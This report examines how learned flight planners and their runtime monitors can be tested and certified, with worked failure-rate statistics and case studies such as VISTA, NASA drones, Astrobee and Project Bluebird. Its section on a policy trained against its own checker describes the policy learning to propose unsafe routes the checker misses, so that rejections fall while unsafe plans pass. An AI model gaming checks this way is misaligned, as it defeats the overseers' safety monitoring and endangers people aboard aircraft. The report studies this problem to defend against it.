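Aviation specialists have tried to define what any product must have before a regulator approves it for use on an aircraft. The work began at a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties that came out of it:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
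- Correctness: the product does what that record requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A plan checker tests plans against a written list of constraints. A plan claim is evidence that a single output is correct by that list, and the policy and rate claims are evidence of correctness for many outputs. None of them is evidence of intent, meaning that the constraints themselves are the right ones. As Holloway notes, a product with mistakes in its requirements can still be correct if it does exactly what those requirements specify. A checker can therefore apply all its rules perfectly and still pass a dangerous plan because no rule on its list excludes that plan.

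Innocuity matters when a plan contains more than the checker examines. For example, a plan might include a speed change at each waypoint. If the autopilot carries out speed changes but the checker reads only positions, altitudes and times, the plan can pass and still make the aircraft fly too slowly. A checker should reject any plan that contains an instruction it does not test.

The property is harder to show for the policy itself, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's parameters to requirements. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose using verification tools before flight to check intent and innocuity, and monitors in flight to catch harmful behaviour that the tools missed. The tools may be less able to check intent than this proposal assumes, because a tool that compares behaviour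 with written rules cannot find a missing rule. A strange result in simulation may still lead an engineer to notice one.

Holloway says that nobody has yet shown conclusively that the three properties are sufficient. Using them also means assuming that somebody has done a safety assessment and that the people involved know what they want. They are most useful for identifying which kind of evidence is missing. A later NASA paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, recommends them particularly for new technologies whose certification standards are still changing, as they are for reinforcement learning.

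### What a passed check leaves open

A checker can apply a constraint exactly and still accept a bad plan if the constraint was written down incorrectly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which sets out a method called AMLAS-RL, contains an example. Its simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and hit an obstacle on at most 10%. The paper numbers a collision as outcome 2 and an arrival as outcome 3, but its printed formulas swap them, requiring outcome 2 on at least 60% of missions and limiting outcome 3 to 10%. A checker given these formulas would accept a vehicle that crashed on 60% of missions and never arrived. The reported results make sense only with the numbers exchanged, so this is probably a slip in the text.

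The vehicle must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The tests compare this limit with the average over all missions, which was 15.5 steps in the main trial. If half the missions spent 1 step in the zones and the other half spent 30, the average would also be 15.5, and half the missions would break the limit.

Even with the right constraints, a plan claim depends on its inputs. Suppose a checker relies on five of them (the weather, the airspace map, the aircraft's weight, its fuel consumption and its performance model) and each is accurate enough on 99.9% of flights. If their errors are independent, all five are accurate on

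0.999⁵ = 99.5%

of flights. On about one flight in 200, the proof would rest on something false. Most of those flights would still be safe, because the margins would absorb the error, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

Designers must decide which conditions the proof should cover. Holloway describes two mistakes: dismissing conceivable conditions as too improbable, and demanding that engineers consider everything anyone can imagine. He adds that considering too few conditions has historically been the greater danger.

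A passed check also does not show that the planner will find a plan next time. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, define reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a response before the deadline. A planner with no bugs can still miss the deadline because its search takes too long on a hard problem. If a planner produced an acceptable plan for 99% of flights, an airline with 1,500 flights a day would need another source of plans for an average of 15 flights a day. These failures would probably cluster on stormy days, when dispatchers are busiest.

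A plan that passes the checks can still be a poor one. If the aircraft has 5,000 kg of fuel on board, a route that needs 4,500 kg and a wandering route that needs 4,900 kg both pass the fuel check. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which two of the older methods for training simulated drones earned strong safety guarantees because the drones had learned to stay almost where they were. An airline could compare the fuel and time of each plan that passes with those of its conventional planner's plan, and treat a large gap as a reason to reject the new plan.

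### One in a million, or eleven

Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and that the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the unsafe ones. Out of a million proposals, 1,000 are unsafe. The checker rejects 999 of them and passes one, so the chance that a proposal is both unsafe and accepted is

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

This assumes that the checker's chance of missing an unsafe plan is the same whatever made the plan unsafe. Now suppose that 1% of unsafe plans are unsafe because of bad data that the checker also uses, such as an old weather file. The checker passes all of those. If s is the share of unsafe plans that rest on shared bad data, u the share of proposals that are unsafe and m the checker's miss rate for the rest, the chance becomes

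u × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 0.001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001] ≈ 11 in a million

An airline with 1,500 flights a day would have an unsafe plan get through about once every two years at a rate of one in a million, and six times a year at eleven in a million.

The table shows how many unsafe plans pass per million proposals, for the same planner with two different checkers.

| Share of unsafe plans that rest on shared bad data | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
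|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 101 | 100.1 |

With 1% shared errors, making the checker ten times better reduces the figure only from 11 to about 10, while giving the original checker its own weather source could reduce it almost to 1. Separate data therefore helps more than better rules once a checker is fairly good.

Engineers also have to measure the miss rate, which is difficult when unsafe plans are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans, they must test it on about 3,000 of them and have it catch every one. A planner that produces one unsafe plan per 1,000 would have to generate about 3 million plans to supply that many. Engineers can write faulty plans by hand instead, but those will contain the faults they have already thought of.

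The assumption that two programs fail independently has a long history. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a popular design in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second for an hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in that hour is about 1 in 90 million. If they do not, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

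Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts of it hard, so a planner and a checker both based on one team's understanding of the airspace could also fail together.

Testing cannot easily show whether versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years and most likely never see one. The team would then have good reason to believe the versions were independent, but its estimate of the joint failure rate would be too low by a factor of 1,000.

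### How many trials a rate claim needs

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So

p ≈ 3/n

After 500 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.6%. One failure in the 500 trials raises that bound to about 0.95%.

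| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The trials must be independent. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The network's final test set has 3,488 real images, which by the formula could support a bound of about 0.09%. But the images come from nine flights, and if images from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is much nearer to nine, which would support a bound of only about 28%.

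The system must also stay the same throughout the trials. If developers retrain a policy after a failure, the earlier trials no longer count in the formula because they tested a different policy. Some statisticians have tried to predict reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input as testers removed six bugs. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The model predicted that the program would reach it once testers had removed 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

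The usual limit for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, is ten times less strict than Butler and Finelli's target of one in 10 billion. By the formula, an operator would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate this. An airline with 1,500 two-hour flights a day would take about 2,700 years to accumulate them. At the stricter target, a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for a single failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can demonstrate such reliability by testing, and that the only alternatives are to accept a weaker target or to stop relying on experiments to establish the figure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the levels that testers can justify "relatively modest".

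Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover a flight-control computer, which takes 10 or more inputs a second, but it might cover a route planner used once per flight.

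For two-hour flights, a rate of one failure per billion flight hours equals two failures per billion plans. Showing by testing that a planner meets that rate takes 1.5 billion trials without a failure. Luise and Lombardi's policy drafts a route in about 1.5 seconds, so 1,000 computers could draft 1.5 billion routes in 26 days. Their whole hybrid planner takes 69 seconds a route and would need a little over three years on the same computers.

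The computing is therefore feasible, but someone still has to decide whether each of the 1.5 billion plans is safe, and Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If the plan checker is used to decide, the trials cannot reveal the checker's omissions. Rare conditions must also occur as often in the simulated flights as in real ones. Suppose a type of weather that the simulator omits occurs on one flight in 100 million and always leads to an unsafe plan. All 1.5 billion trials could succeed, and the real failure rate would still be five times the target.

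Testers can reduce the number of trials by choosing them well. Durand and colleagues tested a runway detector with a method that learns where failures are likely and concentrates its tests there. The detector needed a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 approaches, and showing this with random trials would take 30,000 without a failure. After 33 chosen tests, the method estimated a rate of 58 in 10,000. The researchers deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do next, such as limiting the detector to within 2 nautical miles of the runway. But the estimate relies on a fitted curve between the tested points and on assumptions about how often each distance and glide angle occurs in service.

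### Proofs and tests of the policy itself

Because trials alone cannot support the strictest targets, some researchers try to prove the claim about the policy. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues report in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that such a proof is possible if the network is of limited complexity, its inputs and outputs have restricted ranges, and engineers can state the required conditions mathematically.

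The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Baheri and colleagues explain that its designers modelled collision avoidance as a series of decisions, much as in reinforcement learning, and then compressed the resulting policy into a set of neural networks. In 2017 researchers proved properties of these networks with the program Reluplex, and others later used a successor, Marabou. Durand and colleagues count both as successes, but say formal verifiers in general are slow and do not scale to the networks that real aerospace systems use.

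A proof of this kind covers every input in a stated range. For example, it might show that whenever another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network never advises the drone to continue without turning. But the proof covers each answer separately, and avoiding a collision takes a series of answers. Suppose the network alternates between advising a left turn and a right turn every second. Each answer satisfies the property, but a drone that turns 3 degrees a second only wobbles about its original heading and keeps flying towards the other aircraft.

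To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of both aircraft, and allow for sensor errors and delay in following the advice. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the general point that proofs about a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the system that uses it.

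Work labelled "formal verification" sometimes consists of tests rather than a proof. In *Formal verification of a machine learning tool for runway configuration assistance*, Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam (2025) studied a tool that recommends which runways an airport should use, and in which direction. A NASA group had trained it by offline reinforcement learning on records of controllers' past decisions. The researchers generated 100,000 random winds for each of three airports and tested whether the recommended runways kept the crosswind and tailwind within FAA limits. They then repeated the test with realistic wind sequences based on weather records from 2018 and 2019.

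| Airport | Crosswind limit broken, random winds | Crosswind limit broken, realistic winds | Tailwind limit broken, random winds | Tailwind limit broken, realistic winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denver | 16.7% | 3.7% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 6.2% | 1.3% | 20.3% | 2.6% |

Razzaghi and colleagues report that, overall, 70% of recommendations met the limits in random winds and 94% in realistic ones. They call the method model checking, which normally means exploring every state of a finite model and returning either a proof or a counterexample, but they checked a sample of winds and reported percentages. Those percentages support a claim about how often recommendations meet the limits in the sampled winds. They also refute the claim that the policy always gives safe recommendations, since one unsafe recommendation is enough.

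The logical formulas have a related problem. The paper first gives EG φ its standard meaning, that condition φ always holds in at least one sequence of winds. It later uses EG φ to mean that φ always holds in every sequence, which should be written AG φ. Under the standard meaning, a tool could satisfy EG φ even if it were safe on only one day of the year and unsafe on the other 364.

The tool could not have avoided some of the violations. All the runways listed for Charlotte point north or south, so a strong enough west wind exceeds the crosswind limit whichever one the tool recommends. That probably explains why the paper lists 100% of Charlotte's recommendations as safe alongside a 4.7% violation rate. A useful test would separate bad recommendations from cases where no good one exists. The study tested only wind limits, and the researchers leave overall safety to the controllers.

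Ma and colleagues come closer to a proof. Their method, conformal reachability, does not need a known model of the vehicle. A network first learns to predict the vehicle's next state. The researchers compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories to calculate an allowance for error at each step, as in the conformal prediction described earlier. From each of N new starting states, they calculate the set of states that the vehicle could reach within the allowance, and they count the number V of starts for which every set stays clear of danger. The probability that a whole run is safe is then at least

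(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α is the accepted chance that the real vehicle leaves the calculated sets, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With the study's settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, even a policy that passed from every start would get

(1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 = 83%

More starting states would raise this ceiling only to 85.5%. To raise it further, the researchers would have to choose a smaller α, which would widen the sets and make more starts fail.

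The guarantee also covers only short runs. On a pole-balancing task, the new method kept a high guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the older methods gave a useful one beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, all flights began within a half-metre range in each direction. Ma and colleagues say their main remaining assumption is perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state. A flight planner would need a guarantee that holds for many minutes in uncertain weather and traffic, at a level far above 83%.

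The AMLAS-RL vehicle shows that a policy can pass general tests but fail specific ones. A separate verification team ran 500 missions with randomly placed objects, then 250 that began within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. The team also built a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 missions and ran a model checker on it.

| | Requirement | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
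|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones (average) | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The paper concludes that the vehicle cannot meet two of its three requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and that its developers should return to an earlier stage. The success rates are less certain than the table suggests. The 60.8% measured over 500 missions is compatible with a true rate of about 57%, which would fail the requirement, and the 57.6% measured over 250 missions is compatible with a true rate above 60%. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is more informative than the success rates.

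The model checker calculated exact answers, but for a simplified model whose probabilities came from 5,000 sampled missions. It averaged over all starting positions, so it could not show the weakness near the obstacle.

### When a policy trains against its own checker

Penalizing a policy during training for each plan the checker rejects should teach it to propose fewer bad plans. But this training also rewards the unsafe plans that pass the check.

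When a storm lies between two tested points, a checker with the sampling gap described earlier does not detect that a route clips the storm there. That route is shorter than one that goes around the storm, so it burns less fuel, and it receives no penalty. The policy therefore learns to propose such routes more often, without needing any representation of the checker.

In the earlier example of a million proposals, the checker catches 999 unsafe plans and misses one. Suppose training eliminates the kinds of unsafe plan the checker catches and makes the kind it misses 100 times as common.

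| Per million proposals | Before training against the checker | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans proposed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe plans rejected | 999 | 0 |
| Unsafe plans passed | 1 | 100 |

The policy now proposes a tenth as many unsafe plans, and the rejection rate has fallen from 0.1% to zero, but 100 times as many unsafe plans get through. An operator who watches for a rise in rejections would see nothing wrong. The checker has not changed, but its miss rate has gone from 1 in 1,000 to 100% because that rate depends on which unsafe plans the planner proposes.

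These figures are invented, and it is unclear how far a real route planner would go in this direction. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* warns of a similar effect, in which a vehicle might maximise its reward by always driving in reverse, which could harm its cargo. It recommends tests designed to find such behaviour.

Trying many plans can exploit a checker even without training. Suppose storms block every route, so that all proposals are unsafe, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000. If the planner draws 100 different routes and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

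1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

An operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and be more suspicious of a plan that passes after many rejections than of one that passes the first time.

Developers can also learn a checker's omissions by repeated testing. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure. If developers retrain and resubmit 20 policies that are all this bad, the chance that at least one succeeds is

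1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The final report would then show 500 successful trials and an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, even though the process was likely to produce that result from policies that fail at least 0.6% of the time.

AMLAS-RL and Durand and colleagues both keep the final tests secret from the developers. In AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot access while they work. Durand and colleagues reserve some of the data from every collection campaign for a certification team. When a model fails, that team may tell the developers the general type of failure but may not share the failed cases. Each description still reveals something about the tests, so the team needs fresh test cases for later rounds and a record of how many policies it has tested.

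Ma and colleagues protect the result in another way. They train their policies with a penalty based on calculated reachable sets, so the training resembles the final check. But before that check they recalculate the error allowances from recorded trajectories, and they use 2,000 new starts. If a policy had learned to exploit errors in the predicted motion, its real trajectories should differ more from the predictions, the allowances should grow, and the policy should lose part of its guarantee. A flight planner's developers could similarly compare accepted plans with what happened when aircraft flew them. This would reveal errors in the forecast or the aircraft model, but not a constraint that everyone had forgotten.

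### From safe plans to a safe operation

Plans that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Durand and colleagues write, "Safety is an emergent system property, not a component property". Suppose storms close the direct route to Chicago and a planner sends 40 flights around the north side within an hour. Each plan includes enough fuel, stays clear of the weather and passes the checker. But if the controllers there can handle only 25 flights an hour, the 40 plans together create a hazard that none of the individual checks covers.

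A claim that an operation is safe starts from the hazards, not the planner. Engineers list what could go wrong, judge how severe each outcome would be, and set a maximum rate for each. They then show how the planner, the checker, the monitors and the people together keep each outcome below its maximum rate.

The planner with shared bad data lets 11 unsafe plans in a million through, which is 5.5 per million flight hours if each flight lasts two hours. If each of those plans would end in a catastrophe unless something stopped it later, the remaining protections, which include the on-board monitors, the crew, the controller and the backup manoeuvre, would have to stop all but 1 in 5,500 to meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Ten of the 11 unsafe plans got through because of bad data, and a monitor that reads the same weather file would miss those ten as well.

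The engineers would have to argue that the later protections fail independently of the checker. Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment could show this assumption to be false but, as with the voting programs, could not confirm it at such low failure rates. The argument has to come from the design. For instance, a crew looking at its own weather radar does not depend on the file that misled the checker.

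Much less evidence is needed if the worst outcome is less severe. In the classification that Durand and colleagues reproduce, a failure with major but not catastrophic effects must occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n formula, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which the airline with 3,000 flight hours a day would collect in 100 days. An operator can therefore gather direct evidence for a planner whose worst mistakes a dispatcher or crew has time to correct, but the same airline would need 2,700 years for a planner whose mistakes nobody can correct.

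## How far have learned planners and their monitors been tested?

In-flight revision needs a planner that finishes in time, monitors that detect when a route has become unsafe, a backup manoeuvre, and a person who can intervene. Engineers have tested all of these, but mostly one or two at a time. In the two best-documented flight campaigns, the monitors supervised a human pilot and an ordinary autopilot rather than a learned planner.

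| Test | Learned component | Limits or hazards covered | Who could intervene | Part of in-flight revision it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 VISTA flights, 2024 | None; a pilot gave the commands | g-load, altitude and a geographical boundary | The pilot | Monitor and backup turn |
| NASA drone flights, 2021–2023 | None; a commercial autopilot followed waypoints | Obstacles, battery, radio, satellite navigation, boundaries and people below | A pilot with a cut-off switch | Monitors and automatic choice of backup |
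| Astrobee robot on the space station, 2025 | A network that proposes a first trajectory | Speed, force and distance from obstacles | Operators on the ground | Fast planning on a small on-board computer |
| Project Bluebird's supervised trial (not yet run) | A policy that recommends instructions for aircraft | The policy's recommendations and the controller's responses | The air traffic controller | Advice that a person approves |
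| Embry-Riddle simulations, 2026 | A flight controller | Formal design limits | Only the monitor | Monitor around a learned component |

### A fighter pilot tries to break the limits

VISTA is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can help fly it. In September 2024 a pilot flew it with a monitor called Guardrails, which uses a barrier-based method. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and calculates the smallest margin, h, that would remain along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

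command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a constant that sets how late the backup takes over. Suppose the pilot rolls towards the boundary at 10 degrees a second, while the backup calls for the same roll in the other direction. When λ is 0.25, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary, at 5 degrees a second. At 0.5 it does not roll at all, and at 1 it follows the backup completely.

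The pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, in one case repeatedly for ten minutes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that the aircraft stayed inside the boundary and between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet at all 14 test points over five flights. It exceeded the g-load limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the monitor relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot kept pushing down. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

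With no failures in 14 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 19%. These trials are more informative than random ones because the pilot was looking for a way through, much as a policy might learn to exploit a checker. But Guardrails sometimes banked the jet to 75 degrees, and a level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, more than an airliner is designed for, so an airliner would have to start turning much earlier.

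Blending also works only for steering. If one safe route passes north of a storm and another passes south of it, their average goes through the storm, so a monitor for routes has to choose one.

### Drones that chose their own emergency landing

NASA tested automatic responses to hazards on an eight-rotor drone. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 61 flights in which the monitors only logged what they would have done. In the next 54 flights, the monitors could send their commands to the autopilot. A pilot could cut that connection with a switch on the radio controller.

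Each hazard had a fixed threshold and response. The drone hovered if it came within 50 feet (about 15 metres) of an obstacle. It landed at once if the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left or if satellite navigation failed, and flew to an assigned landing place if the pilot's radio link failed. When several alarms sounded together, landing at once took priority, followed by flying to the assigned landing place, then hovering. The system checked the drone's position against the obstacle map twice a second, so at 10 metres per second the drone could cover 5 metres of the 15-metre warning distance between checks.

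The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the drone flew over an empty test range. Engineers could create dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but they could only confirm that the system did what they had designed it to do. On one flight, the software calculated that a crash would be very dangerous for the dense crowd below and immediately started landing the drone between two virtual buildings. This followed the rules, but flying away from the crowd first might have been safer. The autopilot offered only a few modes, such as hover and land, and the pilot took over after each response and flew the drone past the hazard. A planner that could propose a new route would give the system another option.

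In an unscripted event on the last flight, the telemetry signal weakened near a virtual building, and the autopilot's own failsafe sent the drone towards a landing place before NASA's system acted. The pilot had to stop the drone and wait about a minute for the signal to recover. Ancel and colleagues list coordination between independent decision-making functions as a subject for further work. A learned planner would add another such function.

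### A learned first guess on the space station

The closest test of a learned planner took place outside aviation, on Astrobee, a 30 cm cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station using air thrusters. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, training a neural network on about 13,000 trajectories that a conventional optimiser had solved. The network proposes a first trajectory, and the optimiser improves it step by step, increasing the penalty for broken limits until the trajectory satisfies them. If the penalty reaches its maximum first, the optimiser reports failure.

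On 13 February 2025 the robot flew 18 trajectories, each with several segments. It flew each task twice, once with the optimiser starting from a straight line and once with the optimiser starting from the network's guess. The table shows the average computing time.

| Task | Starting from a straight line | Starting from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
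| Turning | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Avoiding obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

On average, the network saved 7.3 seconds with familiar obstacles and added 1.5 seconds with unfamiliar ones, where its first guess often went straight through the obstacle. At those rates, it saves time overall unless more than about 83% of the obstacles are unfamiliar. But meeting a deadline depends on the slow cases, and the network did not help in those. Banerjee and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar situations and starting without the network's guess.

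A bad guess does less damage here than in Luise and Lombardi's planner, where the network's sketch confines the search to a corridor, because Astrobee's optimiser can move away from the guess. The starting point may still affect the result as well as the speed, since the optimiser finds the best trajectory near where it starts, which may not be the best one overall. Banerjee and colleagues report that starting from the network's guess and starting from a straight line led to the same trajectories, but the average costs differ. The network's start gave a cost 32% lower than the straight line with familiar obstacles and 12% higher with unfamiliar ones.

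The robot began and ended each trajectory at rest, so it could wait for its computer, which an airliner can't do. The robot also lost track of its position in parts of the module with few visual features, even when its planned trajectory was good. The team chose areas with more features, minimized rotation, and added logic to abort the flight and let an operator take over. Even a perfect planner would need a monitor for its position data.

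### The air traffic control trial that has not run

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, trains AI agents to control traffic in a simulated copy of UK airspace. One agent uses a policy trained with PPO to recommend turns and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their routes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of that agent, describes a hypothetical supervised trial in a real sector over London, which it calls a "plausible near-future scenario".

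In the scenario, the policy is frozen and a controller can accept, change or ignore each recommendation. The case study proposes a safety officer, a full record of recommendations and responses, and a possible confidence signal from the critic, the network that predicts future reward. A sudden fall in predicted reward might warn the controller of trouble ahead. But a low prediction does not mean the agent will fail, and researchers would have to compare the signal with real outcomes before anyone relied on it. The agent trained on complete, clean data, and could give worse advice if a radar feed became stale without anyone noticing.

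It is unclear whether the reinforcement-learning agent has passed the project's qualification test. The case study states in one place that the agent has completed the test, and in another leaves open whether it should take the test at all. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the test, which comes from the course for trainee controllers, in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. An instructor watches the agent in three 30-minute simulations that it has not seen before, and grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The researchers tested two agents, Hawk, which follows rules written with experts, and Falcon, which uses optimisation, but not the reinforcement-learning agent.

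Agents failed the first exams. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, explained in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent had to plan less far ahead to keep up in real time, then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power, not the agent's method. The failure shows that simplifying a planner to meet a deadline can make its plans worse.

The project also planned an experiment in 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data, according to Aerospace America. By early December 2026, no published result from that experiment or the supervised trial had been found.

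### Learned controllers in flight, but no learned route

Several projects have combined learned components with monitors. In a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, Zubyk (2026) simulated a learned controller flying between waypoints in normal and disturbed conditions. Zubyk measured how well the system kept to its safety limits, how often it completed the mission and how much computing the monitor added, and described a trade-off between performance and assurance. Because the controller follows waypoints, the simulations test how a monitor limits steering, but not how it judges a new route.

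In the US Air Force programme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor covers 14 limits on simulated satellites, including power and temperature. An operator can choose which trained policy flies, adjust the limits and override the policy with commands. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration of a learned policy with this kind of protection, using drones in place of spacecraft.

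*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) reports flight tests in which monitors protected machine-learning components and drone operations. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of learned control laws on an aircraft in the European category that includes airliners. These laws adapt during flight but do not choose a route.

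A search found no flight test in which a learned planner revised an aircraft's own route. The search was not exhaustive, and companies or air forces may have flown such tests without publishing them. An operator could work up to such a test in four stages.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the planner receives live data and proposes new routes, but nobody flies them. Project Bluebird's version would compare the agent's decisions with those of human controllers, as Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* explains. When a planner's route differs from a dispatcher's, someone needs to judge both, because the planner's may be better. Reviewers could do this without knowing which route came from the planner.

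Shadow operation shows whether real data arrive in time, whether the planner meets its deadlines and how often the plan checker rejects its routes. Monitors can also run in shadow operation, as they did on NASA's 61 logged flights. Ancel and colleagues let the system act only after those flights had given them confidence in its responses.

After each flight, the operator can compare the proposed route with the recorded weather. The aircraft does not affect the storm, so the comparison shows how close the route would have come to it. Traffic is harder to replay because controllers would have moved other aircraft if this one had turned north, and nobody can know exactly how.

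The planner's later decisions also go untested, because each new proposal starts from wherever the crew's route has taken the aircraft. To test a series of decisions, the operator has to fly a simulated aircraft along the planner's route through the recorded weather.

If an airline has 1,500 flights a day and 2% of them need a new route in the air, it reroutes 30 a day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted routes are unsafe, it would need about 3,000 safe ones in a row, which would take 100 days. This assumes the routes are independent, but the routes of 30 flights avoiding the same line of storms are not. If each day counted as only one trial, the airline would need eight years, and the real time is somewhere between these two figures.

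The evidence for moving to the next stage should therefore cover at least a full year, so that it includes winter ice and summer storms. The planner should meet its deadlines at a rate the operator set beforehand, and the rejection rate should stay steady. No accepted route should turn out to be unsafe in the recorded weather. An operator can tolerate some uncertainty because the crew still decides at the next stage.

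### Advice to the crew

The planner now shows its routes to the crew, who can ignore them or ask the controller for a new clearance. The Bluebird case study warns that people who supervise good automation can drift into passive monitoring, even when the system only advises. Explanations may help, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic.

As with dispatchers, the airline can measure this by planting flawed routes, here in simulator sessions. If crews catch all of 29 independent flawed routes, the airline can be 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of such flaws, because

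0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Crews may be more alert in a simulator than on an ordinary night flight, so the real rate could be lower.

The airline should also record why crews refuse routes that the checker has passed. Each refusal for a safety reason may reveal a missing rule. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next refusal will have a reason nobody has seen before. It divides the number of reasons that have appeared exactly once by the total number of refusals. If 6 reasons have appeared once among 200 refusals, the chance is about

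6 / 200 = 3%

This assumes that future flights resemble past ones. The airline could move on once crews reliably catch planted flaws, new reasons are rare, and engineers have added rules for the old ones.

### Revision with approval

At this stage, the program prepares and checks a complete new plan, and the autopilot flies it once the captain and controller approve. Approval takes one action instead of several, which saves time but makes it easier to approve a route without thinking.

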